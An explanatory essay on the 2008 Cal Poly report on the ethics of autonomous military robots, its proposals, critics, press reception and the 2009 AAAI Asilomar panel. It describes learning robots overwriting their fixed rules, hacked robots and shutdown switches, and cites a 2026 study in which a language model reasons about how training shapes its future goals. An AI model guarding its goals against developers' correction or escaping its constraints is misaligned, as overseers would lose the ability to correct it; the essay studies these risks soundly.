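# Cal Poly's Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group and the ethics of military robots, 2008 to 2012

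## Why did the US Navy pay philosophers to study robots in 2008?

In December 2008, two philosophers and a roboticist at California Polytechnic State University, San Luis Obispo (Cal Poly) finished a report of about 100 pages on the ethics of robots that can kill. The US Office of Naval Research, which funds research for the Navy, paid for it. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) asked how engineers might get an armed robot to obey the laws of war, who should be responsible if it broke them, and how much testing it needed before anyone sent it into battle. They called the work preliminary and hoped that policymakers, soldiers, scientists and the wider public would use it.

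### The group and its money

A research group formed around the philosopher Patrick Lin at Cal Poly in 2007. It was first called the Nanoethics Group and began by studying nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Very few American researchers worked on the ethics of technology at the time, according to *Early Detection Systems for Technology Ethics* in Cal Poly CLA News. Interest in military robots grew during the Iraq War, and Lin worked with Keith Abney, a philosophy lecturer, and George Bekey, an engineer, to write about them, Abney told Mustang News, the student newspaper.

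Bekey had founded the robotics laboratory at the University of Southern California and written a book on autonomous robots. The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's press release, *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009), also lists three consultants. Colin Allen of Indiana University and Wendell Wallach of Yale had just published *Moral Machines*, a book on teaching robots right from wrong. Peter Asaro of Rutgers, who had written about robots and legal responsibility, contributed to the report's chapter on law.

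Two versions of the report survive, with the same table of contents and the same date, 20 December 2008. In version 1.0.4, Lin and colleagues call themselves the Ethics & Emerging Technologies Group and credit one Navy award, N00014-07-1-1152. Version 1.0.9 has the group's later name, Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, and adds a second award, N00014-08-1-1209. A blog post, Moral Machines' *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2009), announced the report under the group's older name on 1 February 2009, a day before the public release, so version 1.0.9 may well be later than its cover date.

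The second award was a general grant to build up research at Cal Poly in areas of interest to the Defense Department, led by the dean of research, Susan Opava. *The California Central Coast Research Partnership* (Opava, Arens and colleagues, 2011) reports on projects in algae fuel, squid tracking and longer-lasting dairy foods for soldiers, and describes the robot study as the second year of work that the first award had funded. So the Navy paid partly because a broad university partnership had room for the subject. The researchers argued that their study fitted naval interests such as protecting troops and gathering intelligence, and that it would help junior faculty start research programmes. Lin praised the Navy's foresight in the press release, but that is a grantee's view of a funder, and the Navy's own reasons may have been different.

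### What counted as a robot in 2008

Lin and colleagues define a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. The most important criterion is thinking, which means that the machine makes some decisions without an outside controller, enough to look as if it were deliberating, whether or not it really is. The definition excludes a remote-controlled toy car, whose operator makes every decision, and a laptop, which waits for human input and barely acts on the physical world. They define a machine's autonomy as the capacity to operate in the real world for extended periods without external control once someone has switched it on, at least in some areas of operation. Programming does not count as external control, since otherwise no machine could be autonomous, and the definition does not require free will or moral responsibility.

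Land mines are hard to classify under this scheme. Patrick Hew, an Australian defence researcher, had proposed measuring autonomy by how long a machine goes before it checks back with a human, which makes an armed land mine infinitely autonomous. Lin and colleagues reply in an appendix that it seems incoherent to call an unthinking object autonomous. Yet in their survey of existing weapons, they allow that mines "may be considered as autonomous" and deny only that mines are robots, because a pressure switch does not think. The appendix fits their purpose better, because they are worried about machines that make choices nobody foresaw, and the length of time a machine runs unsupervised is a poor measure of that.

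By this definition the American military already had many robots, though people still fired nearly all of the armed ones. The Predator, an unmanned aircraft, could carry Hellfire missiles and fly itself to a set of coordinates, but an operator in Nevada or Germany made the final decision to release the missiles. The Navy's Phalanx, a gun mounted on a ship's deck, could fire without an operator. Its radars and computer searched for incoming missiles, tracked them, assessed the threat, fired, and checked whether the target was gone. It was a last line of defence against missiles and did not go looking for enemies. South Korea had the SGR-A1, a fixed sentry gun that Samsung Techwin developed for the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. Its cameras could pick out a person by starlight. A soldier could fire its machine gun, or the robot could fire it on its own.

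Neither of the two guns that could fire by themselves had to tell a soldier from a civilian. The Phalanx shot at missiles. The SGR-A1 was a weapon against people, but its users presumed that anyone who entered the zone was an enemy. With that presumption, the software doesn't have to identify enemies, but a person in the zone may still be lost or trying to surrender. Shooting at missiles could also be dangerous on land. The US Army used a version of the Phalanx close to civilian buildings in Iraq, where fragments of a destroyed missile could fall on people nearby.

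### The rules such a machine would have to keep

The laws of war are the international rules on when a state may use force and how it may fight. Lawyers and philosophers divide them into *jus ad bellum*, which covers the decision to go to war, and *jus in bello*, which covers conduct once the war has begun. A newer branch, *jus post bellum*, deals with the aftermath. The first two are usually independent of each other. For example, an American soldier who took part in the My Lai massacre committed a war crime whether or not the Vietnam War was just.

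Lin and colleagues focus on conduct in war, since robots will not be declaring war any time soon. They identify two basic rules. Proportionality allows no more force than the military goal needs. For example, an army may use artillery to drive an enemy off a hillside, but not a nuclear weapon. Discrimination means distinguishing people an army may lawfully attack from those it may not, such as civilians and the wounded. The rule forbids killing civilians on purpose but allows some attacks that a commander foresees will kill civilians, so a robot that followed the law perfectly would still sometimes kill them.

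Rules of engagement are narrower. They are a military's own orders on when and how its forces may fire in a given mission. Because they change between missions, someone would have to program them in each time. They can also be illegal. Lin and colleagues give the example of an order that lets troops attack across the border of a country with which they are not formally at war.

### Why the authors thought it urgent

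Lin and colleagues report that Congress had called, in a defence act, for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. They feared a rush to market that would put the first machines in the field before anyone had worked out ethical controls for them. That fear is reasonable, but the targets are weak evidence for it, because an unmanned vehicle can still be entirely under remote control. The project summary that Lin, Bekey and Abney later supplied to Opava and colleagues confuses the terms, describing Congress as "mandating that one-third of military robots must be unmanned", although robots are already unmanned.

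The second worry was human conduct. The US Army Surgeon General's Office surveyed soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006, and about 10% reported mistreating a non-combatant when it was not necessary. Fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour, and well over a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life. A second survey in 2008 gave similar results. Lin and colleagues conclude from these figures that a robot need not be very good to be better than a soldier. That conclusion is too hasty, because the survey measured abuse, which often comes from anger or revenge, and a machine feels neither. A robot's most likely failure is to mistake a civilian for a fighter, and the survey did not measure how often human soldiers do that.

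Machines had already killed people by accident. In October 2007, a semi-autonomous South African army cannon malfunctioned, killing nine of the army's own soldiers and wounding 14, according to a press account that Lin and colleagues cite. They also give a civilian example from 2003, when a single fallen tree set off a chain of computer-driven blackouts that spread across the eastern United States and Canada too fast for people to step in.

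A better-known American case is less certain. SWORDS was a small tracked robot that could carry a machine gun. According to early news stories in April 2008, the military had grounded several of them in Iraq after they aimed at friendly soldiers without a command. Later stories contradicted this and reported malfunctions only during development and testing, before deployment. Lin and colleagues give both accounts and say that the full story had not come out. Even if the early stories were right, the case would be a poor example of a robot deciding to shoot, because the gun only moved by itself and a soldier at a safe distance did the firing.

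Lin and colleagues also dispute the idea that robots do only what their programmers tell them. Teams write programs with millions of lines of code that no single member knows in full, and parts of such a program can interact in ways nobody has tested. Robots that learn are even harder to predict, because if designers knew what a robot would learn, they could program it in. The Pentagon's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007–2032*, one of the most comprehensive plans for such machines, did not contain the word "ethics". Lin and colleagues found one sentence in it about risk, a note that some people had raised privacy issues.

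Lin and colleagues' stated purpose was to guide research on military robots, not to slow it down, and they hoped to prevent a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield had already warned that defence organisations might cite the involvement of ethicists to justify going ahead while fixing nothing. Lin and colleagues address this warning, which is to their credit given that the Navy was paying them. They reply that such misuse would be easy to spot, though they concede that it might be noticed too late for the people harmed. They also suggest judging an organisation's commitment partly by how much it spends on robot ethics. Spending seems a poor test, since a military that only wanted to appear ethical would pay for it too.

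### The case for robots, and whether they make war easier

The simplest argument for military robots is that they keep soldiers alive. Roadside bombs had caused over 40% of American casualties in Iraq since 2003, and news organisations credited robots with neutralising 10,000 of them by 2007. Robots also do not tire, and they can process information faster than people. Lin and colleagues expect robots to fight more lawfully than soldiers as well, because fear and rage would not affect them. A robot could hold its fire even if it would be destroyed as a result, and its cameras might discourage nearby soldiers from committing abuses. Following Ronald Arkin, a Georgia Tech roboticist who was working on the technical side for the US Army, Lin and colleagues ask only that robots behave better than humans, not perfectly. They see little moral reason to keep such robots out of a war once the machines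 exist and have passed their tests.

The record of bomb-disposal robots supports sending machines where people would otherwise die. It has little bearing on whether a machine should choose whom to shoot, and the argument about that depends on robots that nobody had built.

Asaro, Sharkey and Robert Sparrow, a Monash University philosopher who also wrote on responsibility for what robots do, objected that military robots might make war more likely if they succeeded in keeping soldiers alive. As Lin and colleagues set out the argument, soldiers' deaths hurt leaders politically, which makes them hesitate to go to war. With robots reducing those deaths, leaders would start wars more readily.

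One reply, which is true but doesn't answer the objection, is that robots change nothing about whether a war is just. A war must still be in self-defence or have some other just cause, do more good than harm, and be a last resort. These conditions determine when leaders may go to war, but the objection is about what leaders will do. If every government kept to the conditions, it would not matter much how easy it was to go to war. The critics think the difficulty of going to war is one of the things that makes governments keep to them.

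Lin and colleagues put more weight on a second reply. If it is wrong to make war easier by protecting soldiers, then body armour and battlefield medicine are wrong too, and an army ought to go back to bayonets so that fighting is as brutal as possible. They call this counterintuitive at best. The reply defeats a blanket objection to anything that makes war less deadly for one's own side. But a critic can make the weaker claim that easier wars are one drawback of a new weapon, to be weighed against the lives it saves. Armour and medicine may easily pass that test, since soldiers still face serious risk and leaders still have to explain deaths. A force that could fight with almost none of its own people in danger might not pass, and the comparison with armour doesn't settle whether it would. Lin and colleagues partly concede this when they call it sensible that war should do some terrible harm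 as a deterrent. Neither they nor the critics, as they report them, offer evidence on how much casualties restrain governments.

They also doubt that other countries would give up robots if the United States did. That is a fair reason not to disarm alone, but it doesn't refute the prediction that robots would make wars more frequent. Finally, they suggest that a military strong enough that nobody dared to fight it might deter wars, as nuclear weapons have done reasonably well so far, though they admit that it could also start an arms race. But the nuclear comparison supports the prediction of more frequent wars, because nuclear weapons deter by making each side expect a war to be ruinous for itself, whereas a robot army reduces what its owner stands to lose.

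## How did the report propose to make an armed robot behave lawfully?

Lin and colleagues held armed robots to Arkin's standard of behaving better than human soldiers, but not necessarily perfectly. Arkin had set out a design for such a robot in a 2007 technical report. In a summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), he wrote that these were very preliminary steps but could at least count as "the beginnings of an ethical robotic warfighter".

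Under the lower standard, engineers only have to make the robot comply with the laws of war and the rules of engagement, or act well in the situations where an army plans to use it. This is a much smaller engineering problem than working out what morality requires in every possible case.

In the report's introduction, a robot has to do better than humans. The chapter on risk sets a lower standard, under which an army may deploy a robot once its mistakes are on average no worse than a typical soldier's. More lawful conduct was a large part of the case for building such robots. One that only matched soldiers would still spare lives on its own side, but it would not protect civilians any better than soldiers do.

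### Rules, learning and character

A robot with a narrow job needs no moral judgement of its own, because its designers can foresee every option it will face and program a response to each. Lin and colleagues call this operational morality. They expected it to fail as robots gained autonomy and entered places nobody had designed them for. Those robots would need functional morality, the ability to assess moral considerations and respond to them themselves.

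In one approach, called top-down, engineers program explicit moral rules or a whole ethical theory into the robot. The most famous rules of this kind are the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. A robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey humans unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the first two.

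Asimov's stories showed how such laws go wrong, and Lin and colleagues give more examples. A criminal could have one robot place dynamite, a second attach the cord and a third light it, so that none of them had enough information to detect the harm. The ban on harmful inaction could keep a robot so occupied with preventing small risks that it never did its job. Without that ban, a robot could start an automatic firing sequence, detect a civilian entering the line of fire, and let the sequence continue. A law against harming humans is also of no use to an army that wants some of its robots to kill.

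Philosophers' theories are not much better. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles that they could want everyone to follow. The objection is that keeping to such rules regardless of the consequences can have terrible results. Utilitarianism, the theory that an agent should do whatever produces the most good overall, looks more like an algorithm, but no computer could forecast all the effects of an action in time. The theory might also call for executing an innocent person to prevent a deadly riot. The forecasting objection is the weaker of the two, because people cannot forecast everything either and get by on rough estimates. Lin and colleagues admit that a robot might do the same, particularly if it only has to match or beat humans.

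In the alternative, bottom-up approach, the robot learns good conduct from trial, error and feedback, as a child does. Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 that programmers simulate a child's mind and then educate it. Engineers could also breed programs over many generations and keep the ones that behave best, but they would first have to define "best", which was the original problem. Learning works well when there is one clear goal, but a soldier has several that conflict. In an unfamiliar situation, a robot would have only its own experience to guide it. The neural networks of the time also produced actions without explanations. Lin and colleagues thought machine learning was far too crude to give a robot a moral education.

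Another idea, "friendliness theory", already combined the two approaches. Its supporters wanted to program intelligent machines to be basically altruistic and then have them learn, in many settings, how to act on that altruism. Lin and colleagues liked that this avoids having to write a rule for every eventuality. They set it aside because a military robot must sometimes kill people, and nobody wants it to be altruistic towards the people it is supposed to kill. That reasoning seems hasty, since a person can kill an attacker out of concern for the victims, but a robot that was kind to each individual it met would be useless as a soldier. The approach they chose instead has much the same structure as friendliness theory but gives the robot a different character.

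Lin and colleagues want the robot to have the character of a good soldier. They draw on virtue ethics, the tradition from Aristotle that judges an agent's character rather than single acts. Virtues depend on roles, so good eyesight is a virtue in a rifleman but not especially in an auditor. A military robot should be fierce towards enemies, helpful to allies and reliable at telling them apart, including in situations its programmers did not foresee. People acquire virtues by practice, much as a neural network builds up general responses from many examples. In the hybrid design, the robot would learn its habits this way, with some explicit rules to check and explain its actions. For the near future, they would settle for a "virtuous partial character" and send the robot only into situations that suited it.

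The proposal lacks detail. It describes the robot an army would ultimately want, but does not specify which rules would be built in, what the robot would train on, or whether a rule or a learned habit would prevail when the two conflict. Lin and colleagues accept that the software of 2008 could not support the design, and offer it to the military for long-term planning.

### The laws of war as a substitute for morality

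Lin and colleagues want engineers to program robots to obey the laws of war and the rules of engagement steadfastly, "as a proxy for a full-fledged morality", until they can build a virtuous robot. One advantage is that these rules are already written down and already bind soldiers. Another is that engineers can proceed without first settling whether morality is objective or which ethical theory is correct.

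This approach is top-down, and the same authors had just argued that a rule-bound robot may "do horrible things" when something happens that its programmers did not imagine. Taking the rules from the Geneva Conventions instead of Asimov does not remove that problem. Their suggestion to restrict where the robot goes helps more, because the designers of a robot that only guards a perimeter have far fewer situations to anticipate.

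Some of the laws also need judgement. Arkin's design follows the philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that soldiers must not intend to harm civilians and must also try to reduce the danger to them, even if that puts the soldiers in more danger. Because a robot need not value its own survival, it could move closer to a target to be sure of hitting only that target, whereas a frightened soldier would fire from a distance. The robot's program would have to specify how close to go, but Lin and colleagues concede that Walzer gives no clear answer.

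Discrimination is harder still, especially when insurgents dress as civilians. John Canning of the Naval Surface Warfare Center proposed that robots target only weapons, not the people holding them. Sharkey replied that a robot might not be able to tell a weapon from a child's ice cream cone. A second proposal was to confine armed robots to zones of heavy fighting, on the presumption that civilians have fled. As with South Korea's sentry gun, people would assume that no civilians were present instead of relying on the robot to recognise them. Lin and colleagues think both proposals are worth considering, and they are right that a robot that aims at weapons gives people some extra protection even if it sometimes errs.

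### Who answers for the robot

A robot that usually obeyed the law would still break it sometimes, and Sparrow (2007) had argued in *Killer Robots* that this alone could make it wrong to use one. He starts from the premise that fighting justly requires someone to be answerable for the deaths. In his view, an army that kills people with no one answerable treats them like vermin. Their relatives deserve to know who decided to kill them and why, and courts cannot prosecute war crimes without someone to charge.

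Sparrow bases his argument on an invented case in which an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not malfunctioned. It knew that the soldiers were surrendering and had a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow finds no one who could fairly be tried for the machine's attack.

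The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer about the system's limits, and if the machine learns from experience, it may make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery, where the officer accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thinks this works for existing weapons, but the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the more the officer takes the blame for the machine's decisions. Holding the machine itself responsible makes sense only if people could punish it, which requires that it can suffer, and in such a way that we would feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. No existing or planned weapon came close to this. If one ever did, its destruction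 would matter as much as a soldier's death, so there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not control them but are too young to bear the blame. This leaves a responsibility gap, in which no one can fairly be held responsible when a machine does wrong. Sparrow thinks that requiring a human to approve each shot would close the gap only temporarily, because combat is getting too fast for human decisions and an enemy can attack the radio link.

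Lin and colleagues reply that a robot should have a "slave morality". It may choose how to achieve the goals others set for it, but it can never change those goals. Such a robot is a tool, however intelligent, and both ethics and military law hold people responsible for their choice of tools. The commander who deploys the robot is therefore responsible for its crimes, unless it was badly made or deliberately misprogrammed without the commander's knowledge. In that case, the manufacturer or programmer is responsible.

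The report also considers robots that learn. One part of the program would change as the robot found better ways to carry out its mission, while another part, containing the laws of war and the rules of engagement, would stay fixed. The report uses the term "rampancy" for a robot overwriting the fixed part. It seeks to prevent this "at all costs", because such a robot would be dangerous and because responsibility would pass from the commander to the machine. It treats prevention as a matter of correct programming and does not explain how to keep the learning from changing the fixed part.

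The reply handles Sparrow's own example well. If the rule against killing people who surrender is fixed, the aircraft will not bomb them just to avoid guarding them. The reply handles mistakes less well. Suppose a robot has a fixed rule against attacking civilians, and over months of patrols it learns to classify men who run from a vehicle as fighters, because such men usually have been. One day it shoots some labourers who are running from an engine fire. The rule is still as the programmers wrote it, but the robot has changed how it recognises civilians, because that part of the system learns. The manufacturer delivered a working product, and the commander had no way to foresee the error.

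According to the report, the commander is to blame for choosing the tool. But Sparrow had already rejected that answer as unfair, and calling the robot a slave does not make it fairer. The answer is easier to defend if the commander knows from tests how often the robot makes mistakes and in what conditions. The comparison with artillery then holds, and a commander who still deploys the robot can fairly be held responsible for taking that risk, though not for the deaths as if the commander had ordered them. This defence works only if the robot stops learning before deployment, since otherwise the test results no longer apply to it.

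Lin and colleagues are less confident later, in their list of open issues, where they write that simply naming the commander "may oversimplify matters" because the real failure might lie with a manufacturer, or with a procurement officer who approved a badly tested design. The law can also split liability, say 10% and 90%, between the parties responsible for a poor recognition algorithm and a bad camera. This is a sensible way to arrange compensation, but it does less to answer Sparrow, because if none of these people could have foreseen a killing, dividing liability among them still leaves no one who could have.

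### Testing, and the first deaths

Much therefore depends on testing, but the dangerous errors in a new machine may come to light only after it has hurt someone. Lin and colleagues call this the first-generation problem. A company can patch internet software when an error appears, but an armed robot may already have killed people by then. They consider letting soldiers judge for themselves whether a risk is acceptable, or asking what a reasonable person would accept, and reject both in favour of objective evidence. But the most convincing evidence that a robot is dangerous is the harm it does, so they write that "we may paradoxically need to use the first deaths" to find out how great the risk is.

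Their remedy is to test the robot in stages. It starts in artificial environments with no people and has to pass increasingly difficult and realistic trials, encountering civilians only at the end. An army may deploy it once the tests indicate that its mistakes are, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's. If it never reaches that level, deploying it may be immoral.

In the chapter on risk, Lin and colleagues say that this should relieve most of the main worries, but a few pages later they explain why it might not. A battlefield is more complex and less orderly than a test site, nobody can anticipate everything that might happen there, and no test can cover every possible use of such a long program. Users still find new errors in ordinary software after companies have tested and released it.

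By a common statistical rule of thumb, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000, and even then only for conditions like those of the trials. The tester also needs the typical soldier's error rate for comparison, which the surveys from Iraq do not supply. Comparing averages can mislead, because soldiers make different mistakes from one another, while a thousand robots with the same software may all make the same mistake on the same day. Staged testing can catch a bad robot and is still clearly better than the rush to market that the authors feared, but it gives much weaker grounds for calling a robot safe.

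### The house with children inside

In one of the report's examples, a commander orders a robot to attack a house where insurgents are hiding. The robot's sensors, which can see through walls, detect many children inside. Its rules of engagement require it to minimise civilian casualties, so it refuses. Lin and colleagues ask whether the army should defer to the robot, which may have better information, or to the commander, who has given a seemingly legitimate order. They also ask who would be responsible for what happened next, and whether human soldiers would start refusing more orders too.

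The report does not settle these questions, and its own claims are in tension. The chapter on the laws of war presents refusal as an advantage, since a properly programmed robot would turn down an immoral order that a soldier might obey. In the reply to Sparrow, a robot with a "slave morality" cannot be blamed because it "literally could not disobey orders intentionally". One can reconcile the two claims by ranking the laws of war above the commander's orders, so that a robot that refuses an officer is still obeying whoever programmed the laws. But then the commander is not the robot's only master. If the robot holds its fire and the insurgents escape and kill a dozen people that night, it makes little sense to describe the robot as merely the tool of the officer who ordered the attack.

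The other difficulty is deciding when the robot should refuse to attack. Taken literally, an instruction to minimise civilian deaths forbids every attack that might kill a civilian, because not attacking always kills fewer. The law permits some of these attacks, so someone has to decide how many civilian deaths a target justifies. Lin and colleagues ask whether the limit is when expected civilian deaths exceed those of combatants, or when they come to half as many, and whether killing one high-ranking fighter could justify killing five civilians. They acknowledge that a robot may need a specific number and that nobody has supplied one.

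Suppose the house contains three insurgents and five children. Under a rule that civilian deaths must not exceed combatant deaths, the robot does not attack. If its sensors miss two of the children, the same rule allows it to attack. If one of the insurgents is a senior commander and the rule allows five civilian deaths to kill him, the robot attacks even when it has detected all five children. A human officer may decide badly, but would be deciding about this particular house. For the robot, a programmer or a lawyer would have made the decision months earlier by entering a number. The report's answer to Sparrow names the commander and the manufacturer of a faulty robot, but does not obviously cover that programmer or lawyer.

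The plan to fix a machine's goals and let only its means change looks harder to carry out now that developers train their models instead of writing out their rules, because the same training shapes both the goals and the means. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) presents evidence that the choice of data for the first stage of training affects a model's dispositions. Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety lab Apollo Research, found in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that this language model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape later models. It appeared to be protecting what it took to be its developers' goals, but a model could use the same reasoning to keep goals that its developers would want to remove.

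## How was the report received, and did AI researchers share its worries?

The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group released the report publicly on 2 February 2009. Two weeks later, The Times of London said it had obtained a copy. In *Military's Killer Robots Must Learn Warrior Code* (2009), Leo Lewis warned of "untold atrocities" at the robots' "steely hands" and mentioned "a Terminator-style scenario in which robots turn on their human masters". The rest of his story was more sober. Lewis relayed the report's warning about a rush to market, explained that no single programmer understands all of a very long program, and described the plan to combine fixed rules with learning. He quoted Lin as saying that military robots "can't be pacifists" and would need a warrior code.

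Lewis credited the work to California State Polytechnic University, which is not Cal Poly's name. He probably copied the mistake from the cover of version 1.0.4, where Lin and colleagues had made it.

Other writers emphasized a robot uprising more. A second newspaper story from 16 February, which a blogger called Matt reposted, began with the warning that robots "could turn on their human masters" and carried a picture from the film *I, Robot*. Its writer also quoted Lin as saying that Congress wanted all ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, but the figure in the report is a third of ground combat vehicles.

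The technology blogs went further. Engadget's *Navy report warns of robot uprising, suggests a strong moral compass* said that what people don't understand "can eventually hunt us down and kill us". It also presented as fact the disputed story that armed US robots had aimed at friendly targets. Gizmodo's headline, *Navy Says Combat Robots Multiplying Fast, Need “Battlefield Ethics” Pronto*, attributed the findings to the Navy, which had only paid for the report. In another Gizmodo item, the writer was disturbed that "a military report" admitted nobody was in control of the technology.

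### What the authors had written about robots running amok

Like the journalists, Lin and colleagues mention the Terminator by name, but they give robots running amok only two paragraphs in a chapter that lists 24 challenges. A robot might break free of its programming through its own learning, by building other robots without the same limits, or because of a malfunction, a programming error or a hacker. Lin and colleagues did not expect robots to manufacture other robots, or to become intelligent enough to escape their programmed morality, "for quite some time", but they thought hacking was possible in the near term.

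The report treats hacking as a worry because a captured robot, once reprogrammed, lacks a weak point that a captured tank has, which is the person the enemy must put inside it. The obvious precaution is a switch that shuts the robot down, but the enemy might find a way to use it. Engineers could instead let the robot defend itself against capture, but that would make it quicker to shoot and so weaken the argument that robots can hold their fire. Lin and colleagues say that a compromise may be needed but do not propose one. Lewis listed hackers and a "suicide switch" among the report's topics but did not mention the difficulty that the switch creates.

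Lin and colleagues also considered the precautionary principle, under which researchers would stop or slow down until they had dealt with possible catastrophes. They thought it might suit some technologies, but they found many of the dangers in robotics too remote "to warrant a research moratorium or delay", and thought ethicists could study them while engineers carried on. They added that caution is in tension with the outlook of engineers and military planners, which is true but is no reason to think caution would be wrong.

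Machines that escape human control through their own intelligence are a distant prospect, which is a fair reason not to halt research over them. That reasoning does not apply to hacking, which the report called a near-term danger, or to the first-generation problem, which arises as soon as an army deploys its first robot. The report relies on a long period of testing before deployment to deal with the first-generation problem, which in practice means delaying the use of robots, though not research on them.

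Noel Sharkey, who was much more hostile to armed robots, did not believe in an uprising either. He told Times Higher Education in August 2009 (*Danger, danger*) that the danger was people giving "dumb" machines the capacity to kill, and that it had already arrived. Lin and colleagues' worries were closer to his than to most of the headlines.

### Readers' objections

The technology writer Nicholas Carr quoted the report at length on his blog. In *The artificial morality of the robot warrior*, he asked whether ethics can be separated from emotion, and whether a robot that learned morality might also develop emotions. His first question bears on the argument for robots, because Lin and colleagues count the absence of fear and anger as an advantage. Sharkey (2012), in *Killing Made Easy*, pointed out that a robot would not feel sympathy or remorse either. How much that matters depends on how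 often soldiers spare people whom the rules would have let them shoot.

One of Carr's readers, David Evans, described a meeting the previous February at which ethicists, military lawyers, engineers and procurement staff had discussed such weapons. By his account, they concluded that deploying one might be a war crime unless the army could program in the rules of engagement or guarantee that everyone in range was a combatant, which shocked the people who bought the weapons. This is only one man's recollection in a blog comment, but the two conditions closely match the report's proposals to program in the rules and to confine robots to zones of heavy fighting.

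A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where many members worry about advanced AI, had a more basic complaint. After skimming the report, the commenter thought it glossed over the difficult part, which is giving a machine a correct morality. The authors justified their approach by saying that these robots would have a definite mission and orders to obey, and would not be generally intelligent. The commenter replied that some of the abilities described sounded about as hard to build as general intelligence. That seems right about the robot with a good soldier's character, but less fair to the short-term plan, which was to use the laws of war instead of a correct morality. Even so, a robot that has to tell a farmer from a fighter in a village may need a good deal of general understanding.

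### Ethics as cover

Sharkey's warning that militaries might use ethicists as cover also applied to the report itself. Lin and colleagues had answered that it would be "readily apparent" if defence organisations ignored their experts. That is hard to reconcile with their own conclusions, where they say much of the work on military robots is probably secret and ask for more disclosure. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone took the advice without seeing the work.

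By 2012 Sharkey was making a similar point about Arkin's plan to give robots an artificial conscience. He thought military public relations staff could use it to calm political opposition while civilians went on dying, and that it might also help shift the blame for those deaths from commanders to machines.

The press had already supplied some of that reassurance. Two months before the Cal Poly report came out, Shipman (2008) wrote in a Telegraph story, *DOD wants to build ethical Terminators?*, that the US Army and Navy had both hired experts in machine ethics and that the military was planning robot soldiers "that will not be able to commit war crimes". Nobody had built such a robot, and Lin and colleagues did not promise one. The wording was the newspaper's, not the Pentagon's, but a reader could easily have taken the hiring of ethicists as a sign that they had solved the problem.

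### The AI researchers' own panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, counting the two chairs. They include Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden. One subgroup, led by David McAllester, studied the pace of progress and fears about losing control of AI. A second, led by Milind Tambe, was supposed to study the nature and timing of disruptive advances but reported on short-term challenges instead. David Waltz led the third, on ethics and law.

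After several months of email and phone calls, the panel met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, genetic material that scientists have cut and recombined. Horvitz and Selman liked the association with scientists taking responsibility for their work, but thought the two situations were very different. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their research, after a sudden advance. AI had been progressing steadily, at a pace its own researchers openly called somewhat disappointing.

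Horvitz and Selman published the panel's interim findings in August 2009, in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, in which computers would design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The first subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. But members also agreed that research into "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" would be valuable for reducing surprises. Some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, to make it easier to work out how likely one was.

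The other two subgroups dealt with more immediate problems. One recommended research on protecting privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning and their uncertainty, and on handing control smoothly between machines and people. It also warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that learns about its victims over a long period and then acts in secret. The legal subgroup asked who would be liable when a system that makes its own decisions does something harmful that nobody foresaw. Weapons came up once in that discussion, when Horvitz and Selman gave "the targeting of weapons" and medical treatment as examples of high-stakes decisions.

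Newspapers treated the panel much as they had treated the Cal Poly report. On the whole, the scientists were not worried that machines might outsmart people, but a New York Times story from 25 July 2009, listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, had the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

### Was the panel a response to the Navy report?

Horvitz convened the panel in 2008, and its members had been talking for months when they met at Asilomar, five days after the Times story. The Cal Poly authors released their Navy report less than three weeks before that meeting, so the panel was not convened in response to the report.

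The panel's terms of reference, which AAAI published, give other reasons for setting it up. They cite the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote about a possible intelligence explosion, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about an AI "singularity". They also mention popular films and Asimov's laws. Neither the terms of reference nor the interim report mentions the Navy study.

The two groups had no members in common either. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who had both advised the Cal Poly authors, remarked in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that nobody from the machine ethics community had been at Asilomar. Some panellists may have read the Navy report or the newspaper stories before they met, but nothing in the panel's documents suggests that this affected their work.

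### Where the two groups differed

Neither group expected a machine to become intelligent enough to escape human control any time soon. Lin and colleagues still wanted designers to guard against this, while the panel's first subgroup put more emphasis on reassuring the public.

The panel's idea, verification, was better in principle than the Cal Poly plan's dependence on testing, which cannot cover every situation. Verification aims to establish beforehand what a program can and cannot do. If engineers could do this for an armed robot, they would fill one of the largest gaps in the plan. They would still have to describe the conditions in which the guarantee holds, which is very hard to do for a battlefield.

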